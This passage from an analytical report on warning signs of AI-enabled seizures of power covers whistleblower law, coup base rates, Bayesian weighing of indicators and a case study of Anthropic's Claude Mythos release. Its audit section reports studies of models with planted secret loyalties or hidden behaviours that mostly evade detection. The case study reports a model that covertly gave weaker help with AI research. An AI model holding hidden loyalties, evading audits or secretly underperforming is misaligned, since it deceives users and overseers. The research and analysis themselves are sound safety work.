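Enforcement is also just beginning. The law firm Akerman observed that neither California nor New York had a clear way to verify that companies follow their own frameworks. Illinois will require a yearly independent audit and, according to METR (2026), a published summary of the findings. New York's oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The state's attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

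The EU's broader definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, public security or society as a whole, so it could reasonably require a company to consider power concentration. However, the Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Its disclosures also go mainly to regulators, a difference that Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out.

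California's new AI law forbids companies to punish covered employees who report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) credits the law with recognising that employees need a secure channel and reminders of their rights. But it protects only employees responsible for handling the risk of serious incidents. An earlier version also covered contractors, but the legislature removed them. Employees must also reasonably believe that there is a catastrophic danger, as the law defines it, or that the company has broken the law. An engineer on another team who saw the access list for a new model shrink to one name would probably not qualify. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking, but it probably wouldn't protect the engineer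 either, because shrinking an access list is legal.

Companies could close part of this gap without new legislation, because the act requires them to comply with their own published frameworks. If a company committed in its framework to logging everyone's use of its strongest models, including the chief executive's, exempting anyone would break the law, and any employee could report it with legal protection.

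### The loss of human witnesses

Whistleblower laws don't help if there are no employees to report wrongdoing. Forethought warns that a leader with advanced AI could develop weapons without human workers who might expose the project. AI could also replace the people who would otherwise rewrite a government's instructions or train a model. If each witness has the 5% chance of reporting used in the earlier example, cutting the number of witnesses from 40 to ten raises the chance that nobody reports from about 13% to 60%.

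The number of witnesses is therefore worth tracking separately from the number of jobs. For each sensitive power, such as changing the instructions of a tax authority's AI, analysts could count the people who would see it used, do not depend on the leader for their job, and have a safe way to report. A company might replace a thousand customer service staff without losing any such witness, then lose nearly all of them by replacing six people who review changes to its AI's training, which would barely show up in payroll statistics. A reasonable first threshold for a warning would be the count halving within a year or dropping below five.

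Automation can also improve the evidence, because AI systems can record every instruction they receive, and a complete log is more reliable than an official's memory. The log helps only if someone outside the leader's control has a copy. A legislature that allows a government to automate an office could require the system to send its logs to the auditor automatically.

An AI system that refuses illegal orders is a useful safeguard, but analysts should not treat it as an independent source of evidence if the leader can rewrite its instructions.

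### How far audits can detect secret loyalties

Lamerton and Roger built small models that secretly favoured one politician, then tried five ways of exposing the loyalty by questioning the models from outside. None worked when the auditors did not know whom the models served, even if they knew the circumstances in which the loyalty would appear. When the auditors knew the politician's name, the best method exposed the loyalty in 17% of 30 answers, and most results were below 10%.

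False alarms were also a problem. In one test where the auditors had full information, reviewers saw loyal-looking behaviour in 40% of conversations with the smallest loyal model and 70% with an ordinary copy of the same model. There were only 20 conversations with each, but the result shows why auditors need to compare a suspect model with one known to have no such loyalty.

Checking the training data worked better. When planted examples made up 12.5% of the data, five of the seven examples that an AI monitor rated most suspicious were planted. When they made up about 3%, one of the top three was. These samples are tiny, and Lamerton and Roger expect that a more sophisticated attacker could evade the check. The check also requires access to the training data, which outside auditors often lack.

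*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of hidden behaviours, using 56 models that each had one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. An AI investigator had ten guesses per run to identify the behaviour. Its guesses included the right answer in 35.5% of runs when it used ordinary conversation and in 58.0% with the best tool. Tools that examined the models' internals did worse than the best questioning tools. This is a reason for caution about Lamerton and Roger's later suggestion that access to a model's internals might succeed where questioning fails. The investigator also did worse on models trained more thoroughly not to confess.

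The 58% figure includes behaviours such as flattery, which are much easier to notice than secret loyalties, so it is not a detection rate for secret loyalties. Every model tested had a hidden behaviour, so the test did not measure how often the investigator would wrongly report one in a clean model. An earlier study, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, reported that an AI auditor found a hidden objective 13% of the time, or 42% when the researchers combined many runs. That study used a different test, so the higher scores in 2026 do not prove that auditing has improved.

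For now, a clean audit is only weak evidence that a model has no secret loyalty. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* finds limits in all the main defences: checks on training data, tests of behaviour, examination of a model's internals and monitoring during use. It recommends that governments get their models and evaluation tools from different suppliers, because someone who can tamper with a model might also be able to tamper with its monitor.

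A positive result also needs careful interpretation, because suspicious behaviour can arise without a plot. The agenda describes how, in July 2025, xAI's model Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. The company said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of its own origins. An auditor would still be right to record such behaviour in any company's model.

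Auditors do better when they know whom to test for, and a warning system can supply names. The list should include the leaders of every major party, government and AI company that could plausibly benefit, so that listing someone does not amount to an accusation. Even then, testing for 50 people in 100 possible circumstances, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 100,000 conversations. Analysts could use the other indicators to decide which combinations to test first.

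### How a watched actor adapts

The people an indicator list is meant to monitor can also read it. They can learn from a published threshold how far they can go without attracting attention. For example, American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers responded by making several smaller deposits. In 1986 Congress made it a crime to split transactions to avoid the report.

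Political steps can be split in the same way. One order that gives a leader control of the government's AI systems might alarm people, whereas five minor administrative changes with the same effect, spread over two years, might not. Analysts should measure change from a fixed starting date as well as from the previous report. They could then see, for example, that four offices had to approve a change to the systems' instructions three years ago and only one has to now, even if many small orders produced that result.

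An actor can also set off an indicator on purpose. A president's staff might spread rumours of an armed robot guard, wait for the watchers to raise the alarm, and then invite journalists to inspect a fleet of cleaning robots. People would be slower to believe the next warning, as Israeli intelligence was in October 1973 after the war scare in May. Watchers can protect themselves by asking for an explanation before they publish, reporting what they observed without guessing at motives, and relying most on indicators that are expensive to fake, such as the removal of trucks from the Soviet harvest, rather than on rumours, which are easy to start.

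Avoiding an indicator sometimes makes a takeover harder, which is welcome. For example, a leader who wants to avoid indicator 9 has to leave the auditor in place with full access. Indicators tied to a step that a plotter needs will often have this effect. Indicators based on outward signs, such as aggressive speeches, don't have it, because a plotter can stop making them without changing the plan.

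### Publishing the list or keeping part of it private

One reason to publish the indicators is that the people best placed to observe a domestic power grab are clerks, engineers and auditors, who cannot report a sign if nobody has told them that it matters. Grabo complained that collectors left their indicator lists in the safe, and clerks, engineers and auditors would have no access to a list kept there. Publication also lets outsiders check that those monitoring the indicators apply the same tests to every party and company, and a dated list shows that they did not invent an indicator to fit a suspect. Honest leaders can see which actions will cause alarm and explain them in advance.

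Keeping indicators secret makes them harder to avoid or trigger on purpose. This is a strong reason for secrecy in military intelligence, where the adversary is abroad. It is weaker here because a head of government may be able to demand the list from officials, and a company leader may hear of it through staff who serve as advisers. The list would then be hidden from the public but known to the people it was meant to watch. A secret list of suspicious behaviour by politicians would also look like a plot if it leaked.

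The best arrangement is probably to publish the indicators, the reasons for them and the thresholds, but to keep the details of measurement private, including inspection dates and the names of sources. For indicator 4, everyone could know how the test works, but only the testers would know the 200 illegal orders. A researcher who co-wrote *A research agenda for secret loyalties* suggests a similar division for research, in which scientists publish their studies of secretly loyal models without explaining how they made the models.

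The private indicators need their own check, because watchers who can change their questions in secret could design a test that a particular government would fail. They could deposit a sealed copy of each test with a court before using it, and publish the questions after retiring them. Sources' names would have to stay sealed for much longer.

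## Base rates: how often power is seized and how well seizures have been predicted

When an indicator occurs, an analyst also needs to know how common attempts to seize power are. If one country in five had an attempt under way, fairly weak evidence would justify an investigation, but if only one in five thousand did, the same evidence would nearly always have an innocent explanation. Nobody has yet completed an AI-enabled seizure of power, so the base rate has to come from past coups and takeovers.

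### Coups since 1945

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) introduced the dataset behind most statistical research on coups. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne still update it, and in August 2026 they added an attempt in Niger and announced that substantial revisions would follow. They count illegal and overt attempts by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the sitting executive. An attempt counts as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days.

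The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, covers a wider range of events, including conspiracies that the authorities stopped before anyone acted. The table's figure of 245 successful coups comes from *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a study that uses Powell and Thyne's data.

| | Powell and Thyne, 1950–2024 | Cline Center, 1945 to early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful coups | 245 | 472 |
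| Failed attempts | 246 | 408 |
| Conspiracies stopped early | Outside the definition | 281 |
| Successes as a share of attempts | 50% | 54% |

In both datasets about half of all attempts succeed, but one contains almost twice as many successful coups as the other. The few extra years it covers explain little of that gap, so an analyst who uses a base rate from either dataset must also use that dataset's definition of a coup. The 281 conspiracies are the closest examples in the record to warnings that came in time, but they are an uncertain guide because undiscovered plots are missing and a government may invent a plot to justify arresting its opponents.

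Coups have become rarer. Powell and Thyne count an average of about 65 attempts a decade since 1950, but almost three dozen in the decade to 2010. Quartz's *Coups d’etat have become less common but more successful* dates the decline mainly from the end of the Cold War. The Political Instability Task Force, a group of researchers funded by the CIA, found a similar pattern in a broader category that includes civil wars, genocides and the collapse of democracies. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), Goldstone, Bates and colleagues counted 35 new episodes in 1965–74, 26 in 1975–84, 28 in 1985–94 and 17 in 1995–2003. Africa's Sahel region has since had a new run of military coups.

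Coup attempts are also unevenly distributed. Eleven countries account for 154 of Powell and Thyne's 491 attempts, and Bolivia alone had 23. Over 90% of coups have taken place under non-democratic governments, according to *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, a summary of research by master's students at the London School of Economics.

Few of the routes to AI-enabled power concentration would count as coups in these data. Powell and Thyne's definition excludes a head of government who removes the limits on their own office, because that person is already the sitting executive. It also excludes a company's chief executive, who is outside the state, and secret loyalties, which are not overt. The best match is a group of officers who hack an army's AI. Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2026) found in *Coup leaders* that soldiers led most coups between 1950 and 2020 and civilians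 led only a small number, so even the broader record contains little evidence about plots by civilians.

### How often democracies decline and collapse

The main source on executive takeovers is V-Dem, a project at the University of Gothenburg in which more than 4,200 scholars and other experts score countries on hundreds of aspects of democracy. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses the scores to identify episodes, meaning sustained changes too large to be measurement error. At the end of 2025, 44 countries were in an episode of decline and 18 were becoming more democratic. The world had 87 democracies and 92 autocracies, although the number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95 because the classification of borderline countries is uncertain.

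Of the 44 declining countries, 28 were democracies at the start, and 15 of those (54%) have become autocracies. That share could be too low, because eight of the 13 remaining democracies joined the list only in the last two editions and have had little time to become autocracies. Without them, the share would be 15 out of 20, or 75%. It could also be too high, because countries that recover drop off the list. South Korea left it this year, after its president's attempt to impose martial law in 2024 had failed, and so did Mauritius. A better estimate would follow every decline from start to finish, including those that stopped.

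The typical decline of the past 25 years has been an executive takeover, under governments of both the left and the right. Of the ten steepest declines that did not follow a recent democratisation, eight began in democracies and took place mainly under a head of government. Nord and colleagues now class four of these eight countries (Hungary, India, Mexico and Serbia) as autocracies and still class the other four (Argentina, Greece, Slovakia and the United States) as democracies. Only six countries have had a larger one-year drop in their score since 2000 than the United States had in 2025, although the scores for American elections hardly changed. Five of those six drops came through military coups, and the sixth came when Tunisia's president seized extra powers.

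These scores are expert judgements, and experts in the same field may share political views. For every country on the list, a warning system should check the scores against facts that both sides can verify, such as whether a government obeyed court orders. A falling score is not evidence of a plot or of any use of AI.

V-Dem's method is also slow, because its designers set high thresholds to avoid false positives. It did not identify Cambodia's decline, which it dates from 2015, or Britain's, which it dates from 2020, until it had the data for 2025. So the episodes are useful for estimating a base rate but would make poor warnings. They suggest that executive takeovers have usually allowed years of lead time. Hungary, for example, was a liberal democracy when its governing party took office in 2010, and became an autocracy in 2018.

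### Which countries to compare

The estimated chance that somebody will seize power in a particular rich democracy next year depends heavily on which countries and events an analyst treats as comparable.

| Comparison group | Event | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries since 1950 | Coup attempt | 491 in about 12,000 country-years | 4% a year |
| All countries since 1950 | Successful coup | 245 in about 12,000 country-years | 2% a year |
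| Countries with over 500,000 people, 1955–2003 | Start of political instability | 141 in about 7,500 country-years | 1.9% a year |
| All democracies since about 2008 | Collapse in an episode still on V-Dem's list | 15 in roughly 1,600 country-years | About 1% a year |
| Eight steep declines under a head of government | Collapse so far | 4 of 8 | 50% in total |
| 30 rich democracies over 50 years | Completed seizure of power | None, on a strict definition | Probably below 0.2% a year |

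A country-year is one country observed for one year. The fourth rate is rough and probably too low, because the list omits collapses in finished episodes, such as Türkiye's. The 50% figure describes countries whose democracies had already declined steeply, so it cannot serve as the starting estimate for a healthy democracy.

The first two groups have plenty of cases, but most were in countries with politically powerful armies and a history of coups, so they are weak evidence about Canada. The rich democracies are a closer match but have almost no cases. Executive takeovers resemble the route that nonplus considers most dangerous, but the known ones mostly moved only as fast as legislation and court appointments allowed, and an AI-enabled one could go faster.

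Even the definition of "rich democracy" is open to argument. The group has one collapse if it includes Hungary, which the World Bank classes as a high-income country, and none if it is restricted to Western Europe, North America and a few long-standing democracies elsewhere. The base rate also depends on which event is counted. South Korea, a rich democracy, had a failed attempt in 2024, which would raise the rate of attempts without affecting the rate of completed seizures.

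Analysts should choose the comparison group before they look at a particular leader, for the same reason they name indicators in advance. Otherwise, people who already suspect a president and people who support the president can each pick a group that favors their view. Reporting the result for at least two groups makes this harder.

### When there are no cases

The risk of a seizure of power can be above zero even if the record contains none. Suppose that each country-year carries the same small chance, *p*, of a completed seizure. The chance of seeing none in *n* country-years is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An analyst can reasonably reject any value of *p* that puts this chance below 5%, because a record with no seizures would then be surprising. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of approximately 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

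Thirty rich democracies observed for 50 years make 1,500 country-years. With no cases, the upper bound on the annual rate is 3/1,500, or 0.2%. That risk is low for any one country, but if it were the true rate, the chance that at least one of the 30 would fall in the next 30 years would be about 83%. The 50-year record therefore cannot rule out a serious danger to the group. If Hungary counts as a case, the best single estimate is one in 1,500, or 0.07% a year, and the upper bound rises to about 0.3%.

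The calculation wrongly treats the country-years as independent. Fifty years of Swiss democracy are closer to one long observation than to 50 separate tests, and the rich democracies also shared alliances and a long period of growth. If the 1,500 country-years contain only as much information as 300 independent ones, the bound is 1% a year. The rule gives no bound for a country whose government runs largely on AI, the situation that matters most here, because there are no such country-years yet.

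### Forecasting instability

Some researchers have tried to improve on base rates by forecasting which countries are in danger. The Task Force's model used four variables: regime type, infant mortality, armed conflict in neighbouring countries and state-led discrimination against minorities. Regime type was the best predictor, and partial democracies split between hostile factions were in particular danger.

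Goldstone and colleagues built the model as a case-control study, a design that medical researchers use to study rare diseases. They matched each of 117 onsets of instability with three stable countries from the same region and year, and compared the countries' conditions two years earlier. For an African country where instability began in 1969, for example, they compared its condition in 1967 with that of three African countries that stayed stable. They set the cut-off so that the rates of missed onsets and false alarms were equal. The model classified over 80% of cases correctly two years ahead.

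That was a good result from four variables, but it would not transfer easily to a warning system. A quarter of the observations in the study preceded instability, compared with about 2% in the world. The stable countries had also been calm for at least seven years, so the model was not tested on borderline cases. And a decline in democracy counted only if a country lost six or more points on a 21-point scale within three years, so a leader who spread the same loss over eight years might never have appeared in the data.

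PoliSciData's *Political Instability Prediction Model's Accuracy Declined After 2004* summarises a later test, which found that the model worked well for 1995–2004 but significantly less well afterwards. The Arab uprisings account for only part of the decline.

The LSE students built newer models using data on coups in 150 countries between 1980 and 2024. The strongest predictor was the military's influence in government, which was more than six times as important as the next variable. A coup in the previous five years added about ten percentage points to a country's predicted risk. One model matched each country to the past cases it most resembled. Nine of the ten closest matches for Burkina Faso before its 2022 coup had gone on to have coups. The summary gives no overall accuracy figure, so the Burkina Faso result may be unrepresentative.

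The models missed the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 and the storming of government buildings in Brazil in January 2023. Whether either event belongs in a coup dataset is disputed, but the students reasonably conclude that a model based on military influence and weak institutions cannot detect a crisis that arises from political rhetoric or the erosion of electoral norms. Such a model would probably miss an AI-enabled takeover in a rich country for the same reason.

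Their most useful idea for a warning system is to compare each country with its own past as well as with other countries. Haiti's predicted risk in 2024 was only 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it was 1.57 standard deviations above Haiti's average, and according to the students a coup followed within weeks. But if the scores follow a normal distribution, about 6% of observations, or roughly nine of the 150 countries in any year, will be at least that far above the country's own average.

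### Bayes' rule and the meaning of an alarm

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change a probability. For an alarm, it is:

P(attempt given alarm) = P(alarm given attempt) × P(attempt) ÷ P(alarm)

Suppose that an attempt to seize power is under way in 2% of cases, and that a model is right 80% of the time, both when there is an attempt and when there is not. Out of 1,000 cases, 20 involve an attempt, and the model raises an alarm for 16 of them. It also raises false alarms for 196 of the other 980. Only 16 of the 212 alarms, or about 7.5%, are therefore correct.

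The same calculation is quicker with odds. Before the alarm, the odds of an attempt are 2 to 98. The alarm is four times as likely during an attempt (80%) as otherwise (20%), so its likelihood ratio is four. Multiplying the odds by four gives 8 to 98, or about 7.5% again. The table shows this calculation for other base rates and the likelihood ratio that evidence would need to make an attempt as likely as not.

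| Base rate | Where it comes from | Chance that an alarm is true | Likelihood ratio needed for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | The mix of cases in the Task Force's study | 57% | 3 |
| 4% | Coup attempts, all countries | 14% | 24 |
| 2% | Successful coups, all countries | 7.5% | 49 |
| 0.2% | Upper bound for rich democracies | 0.8% | 499 |

An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without the base rate. An alarm that is probably true in the researchers' sample would almost certainly be false in a rich democracy. Very few single indicators could have a likelihood ratio of 499, so a system for rich democracies will have to combine several.

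A weak alarm still has some value. Of the 788 cases the model does not flag, only four (0.5%) are real, so a flagged country is about 15 times as likely to be a real case as an unflagged one. That is a good reason to send an auditor if the visit costs little, but the evidence is far too weak to justify accusing anyone.

Designers of a warning system also need to know the share of countries where an attempt is under way, which depends on both how often attempts begin and how long they last. Suppose that attempts begin in 0.2% of country-years. If each lasts 30 months, like the one in the invented country, about 0.5% of countries will have an attempt in progress at any moment. If AI shortens attempts to one month, the share falls to less than 0.02%. A much smaller proportion of the same indicator's alarms would then be true, and the people monitoring it would have less time to check them.

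### Does AI make the record a poor guide?

The historical rates come from a world where anyone seizing power needed the help of many other people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states have served human interests only because they could not function without human participation. Tom Davidson, the lead author of Forethought's study of AI-enabled coups, makes a similar point about plotters' need for accomplices. If this is right, seizures have been rare in rich democracies because soldiers and officials would have refused to take part, and seizures will not stay rare once AI replaces those people.

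The base rate of completed seizures is the rate of serious attempts multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose, with invented figures, that serious attempts occur in 0.5% of country-years in rich democracies and that 4% of them succeed. The rate of completed seizures is then 0.02% a year. If AI raised the chance of success to 40%, that rate would rise tenfold even if attempts were no more frequent. It would probably rise further, because people who wouldn't try with a 4% chance of success might try with a 40% chance.

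Past coups and takeovers are still good evidence about motives, how often leaders test the limits of their office, and the excuses they give, but they are weaker evidence about who can stop a takeover. The statistical models depend heavily on variables that measure who can stop one. A model that relies on the army's influence in politics would give a low risk score to a country with an obedient, professional army, and the score would stay low while the government replaced that army with machines.

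The base rate also depends on the period analysts choose. Most of the data begin in 1945 or later, and Davidson's interview with 80,000 Hours includes the remark that democracy is the exception over the broad span of history. Someone who starts from several thousand years of kings and emperors will find concentrated power much less surprising than someone who starts from Western Europe since the 1970s. But older states lacked mass literacy, independent courts and modern electorates, so the longer record is not obviously better.

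None of this establishes how much AI has changed the odds so far. Armies and civil services still consist mostly of people, and as long as they do, historical base rates should remain a fair starting point. Analysts should give those rates less weight in a country as its government automates the jobs of people who could refuse an order. They could decide in advance how to adjust, for example by widening the range of base rates they consider each time the number of people able to block a decision halves.

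### Published estimates

A few people have published probabilities for AI-enabled power concentration or something close to it.

| Source | Probability | Event | Period or conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 10% | An AI-enabled coup | The 30 years from 2025 |
| nonplus | 23% | Fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future | Superintelligence arrives this century, and AI reliably does what its controllers intend |
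| A LessWrong post | Over 50% | Stable autocracy is where society is heading by default | Present trends continue |

Davidson gave the first estimate in a July 2025 podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *How AI could help overthrow governments*, and Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* reports the figure. Spread evenly, 10% over 30 years is about 0.35% a year. Its implications depend on which countries it covers. If it is the risk to one leading democracy, it exceeds the 0.2% upper bound from the historical record and implies that AI makes the future considerably more dangerous than the past. If it is the risk of one such coup anywhere in the world, it is small compared with the historical average of about three successful coups a year.

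The 23% estimate, published in Forethought's newsletter, is for a far more extreme outcome than a coup in one country, and it is conditional on two things. If there is an even chance that both conditions will hold, the estimate contributes about 11.5 percentage points to the overall risk, and any risk in the cases where they don't both hold is additional. According to nonplus, the ranges are wide and the method combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. A model like this can expose inconsistencies, such as routes whose probabilities add up to more than the total, but it adds no evidence beyond its inputs.

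The highest figure comes from *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, which simulates how quickly AI might displace workers and how slowly public awareness, legislation and democratic pressure might respond. In its main scenario, the opportunity to intervene closes around 2027. The post usefully lists specific ways it is likely to be wrong. The prediction will be hard to check, though, because a lack of intervention could mean either that the opportunity has closed or that nobody has used it.

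Averaging the three figures would be a mistake because they describe different events over different periods. They rest on judgement about how capable AI will become, how quickly governments will adopt it and who will object. No forecaster has a record of predicting AI-enabled coups because there have not been any. People who study the danger also probably found it plausible to begin with, and two of the three estimates come from work connected to Forethought, so they are not fully independent.

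A warning system can still use such estimates to test whether a disagreement about the base rate would change a decision. Suppose one analyst puts the chance that an attempt is under way at 0.02% and another puts it at 0.35%. After an indication with a likelihood ratio of four, their estimates are 0.08% and 1.4%, and neither would accuse anyone. If the combined likelihood ratio of the evidence reaches 500, their estimates are 9% and 64%. They can leave the base rate unsettled while the evidence is weak, but they need to agree on a range before strong evidence arrives, because by then each will know which conclusion a given base rate would produce.

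## Weighing several indicators together

An analyst with several indications to weigh starts from the likelihood ratio of each:

Likelihood ratio = P(evidence given attempt) ÷ P(evidence given no attempt)

The analyst then updates the odds of an attempt one indication at a time:

Odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

### Two indications, or one counted twice

If there is a 0.5% chance that an attempt is under way in a country, the odds are 1 to 199. An indication that is ten times as likely to appear when an attempt is under way as when none is raises the odds to 10 to 199, or about 4.8%. A second indication with the same ratio, independent of the first, raises them to 100 to 199, or about 33%.

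Two indications are independent here if, once the analyst knows whether there is an attempt, the first does not make the second any more likely. A notice in the official gazette and a newspaper article about it are not independent. Once the notice is published, the article would probably appear whether or not anyone was plotting, so the estimate stays at 4.8%. Many pairs fall in between. Suppose that, among countries where the first indication has occurred, the second follows in 60% of those with an attempt and 30% of those without. The second indication's ratio is then two, and the estimate rises to about 9%.

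Evidence can also lower an estimate. In month 24, the invented country's auditor asked for the AI systems' logs. If auditors are refused in 80% of attempts to concentrate power and 20% of innocent cases, a refusal has a likelihood ratio of four and raises the estimate from 4.8% to about 17%. An analyst who would have counted a refusal also has to count full access, which has a ratio of 0.25 and lowers the estimate from 4.8% to about 1.2%.

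The ratios are uncertain because nobody has data on how often each indication occurs during an AI-enabled attempt. If the true ratio for each of two independent indications could be anywhere from 3 to 30, the final estimate could range from 4% to 82%, and the analyst should report that range along with the 33%.

### When one event sets off many indicators

Indicators of power concentration tend to occur together because governments and companies respond to the same events. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) describes an example. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Within ten weeks, fear of AI-enabled hacking had led to a restricted release, an executive order on federal screening of selected models before release, and export controls. A similar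 scare could persuade an army to adopt AI faster. Someone working through a checklist might record three or four separate indications that all have the same cause.

Suppose a security scare happens in 10% of years, whether or not anyone is attempting to seize power. During a scare, central control, military adoption and secrecy about models each have an 80% chance of occurring. In a year without a scare, each has a 60% chance if there is an attempt and a 5% chance if there is not. Each indicator then has a likelihood ratio of about five on its own. An analyst who saw all three and multiplied their ratios would get about 122, and would raise the estimated probability of an attempt from 0.5% to 38%. The correct ratio for the three together is about 4.8, which raises the estimate to only 2.3%. The second and third indicators together add nothing to the first, because when all three occur without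 an attempt, a scare is nearly always the reason.

The analyst can learn more by checking whether there was a scare. If there was, the three indications add no evidence and the estimate stays at 0.5%; if there was not, it rises to about 90%. That figure is too high to trust, because a war or some other cause missing from the calculation could also produce all three. Even so, the check is far more informative than a fourth indicator of the same kind. A scare does not rule out a plot, since a plotter could exploit or stage one, like the head of state in one of Forethought's scenarios.

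Analysts can prepare for this by grouping indicators under their likely common causes before a crisis.

| Common cause | Indicators it can set off | What it would not explain |
|---|---|---|
| Security scare | Lead of internal models (6), restricted access (7), centralised development (11) | An exemption from logging for the chief executive |
| Budget cuts | Officials replaced (3), company staff replaced (8), less auditing (9) | Control of the AI systems' instructions passing to the leader's office |
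| Threat of war | One office commanding autonomous weapons (1), dependence on one supplier (10), robotic industry (12) | An armed guard outside the army's chain of command |
| One company's technical success | Lead of internal models (6), dependence on one supplier (10), concentrated computing power (14) | An auditor losing access |

When several indicators in a group occur together, analysts can give the whole group the weight of its strongest member and treat anything in the last column as separate evidence. This rule underweights partly independent indicators, but multiplying the ratios in the example above overstated the evidence by a factor of about 25.

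### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, who spent his career at the CIA, devised a method for comparing several explanations at once. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he recommends it for controversial issues because it leaves a record of what the analysts considered and how they reached their conclusion.

Analysts list the possible explanations and the evidence in a matrix, with the explanations across the top. They rate how consistent each piece of evidence is with each explanation and remove evidence that fits all of them equally well. Then they add up only the inconsistent ratings and provisionally prefer the explanation with the fewest. Finally, they test whether the result depends on a few doubtful items, report on all the explanations, and list future events that would change their minds. Counting only inconsistencies should make it harder to pick a favourite explanation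 and collect support for it, as Israeli analysts did before the 1973 war.

### Why did Anthropic restrict Claude Mythos?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. These groups were to find and repair flaws before attackers had comparable AI, and Anthropic promised them up to $100 million of free use.

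At least three explanations are possible:

- Caution: the company believed that a public release would cause serious harm.
- Commercial advantage: it expected to earn more from scarcity, publicity or a lead over its competitors.
- A bid for exclusive power: its leaders wanted a capability that nobody else could check.

Heuer's method works best when only one explanation can be true, but a company can both be cautious and want money. Analysts can deal with this by asking which motive the company would follow if the two conflicted.

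The restriction does little to distinguish between the three explanations, because they all predict it. It was also not unusual. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a similar model for a small set of companies, and The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* traces the practice to OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019. Anthropic's later actions are more informative.

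On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations and predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within six to 12 months. It also said Anthropic had not yet developed safeguards robust enough for a general release. A week later the company released a public version, Claude Fable 5. It used the same underlying model but passed risky requests to a weaker one, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

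Goldman (2026) notes in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the release came just over a week after Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing. Fable's documentation also disclosed that the model would deliberately give weaker help with advanced AI development without telling the user. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic was using its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, which would increase the imbalance of power. The company apologised and agreed to make the limits visible to users, but did not remove them.

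In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic was using an unreleased model heavily for its own work. Anthropic described the model as one of many exploratory versions it never intended to release. In September, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that safeguards in Anthropic's new models would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often.

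| Event in 2026 | Caution | Commercial advantage | Bid for exclusive power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted release, April | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Access for 150 more organisations, June | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Public version, June | Inconsistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Hidden limits on help with AI research, June | Neutral | Consistent | Consistent |
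| Agreement to show users those limits, June | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Heavy internal use of an unreleased model, August | Neutral | Neutral | Consistent |
| Fewer interruptions by safeguards, September | Neutral | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Number inconsistent | 1 | 0 | 4 |

By Heuer's rule, commercial advantage is the better explanation, but only narrowly, and the result depends on one debatable rating. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes thousands of hours of tests on Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, with help from the American and British governments. The safeguards may have been ready by 9 June, in which case the evidence is not inconsistent with caution either.

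Commercial advantage also fits the evidence well because it is a vague explanation. The profit motive can explain both restricting a model and selling it, so almost nothing a company does will count against it. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* considers why a company would release Fable if Mythos was so dangerous, and finds Anthropic's actions understandable on economic grounds. Analysts could test that explanation only if Anthropic gave up a lot of revenue with no obvious benefit to its reputation or sales.

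The four pieces of evidence against a bid for exclusive power are weaker than they look, because three of them reflect the same policy of opening the model to more users. Suppose a company seeking exclusive power would adopt this policy 20% of the time and any other company 60% of the time. The three together then have a likelihood ratio of one third, which would lower an estimated 0.5% probability of such a bid to about 0.17%. The hidden limits and the internal model raise the estimate a little. A company could also sell a restricted version to millions of people while its leaders kept the unrestricted one for themselves. The public evidence therefore makes a bid for exclusive power somewhat less likely, but provides little information about who inside Anthropic can use its strongest models or whether anyone records that use.

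### A danger that does not depend on motive

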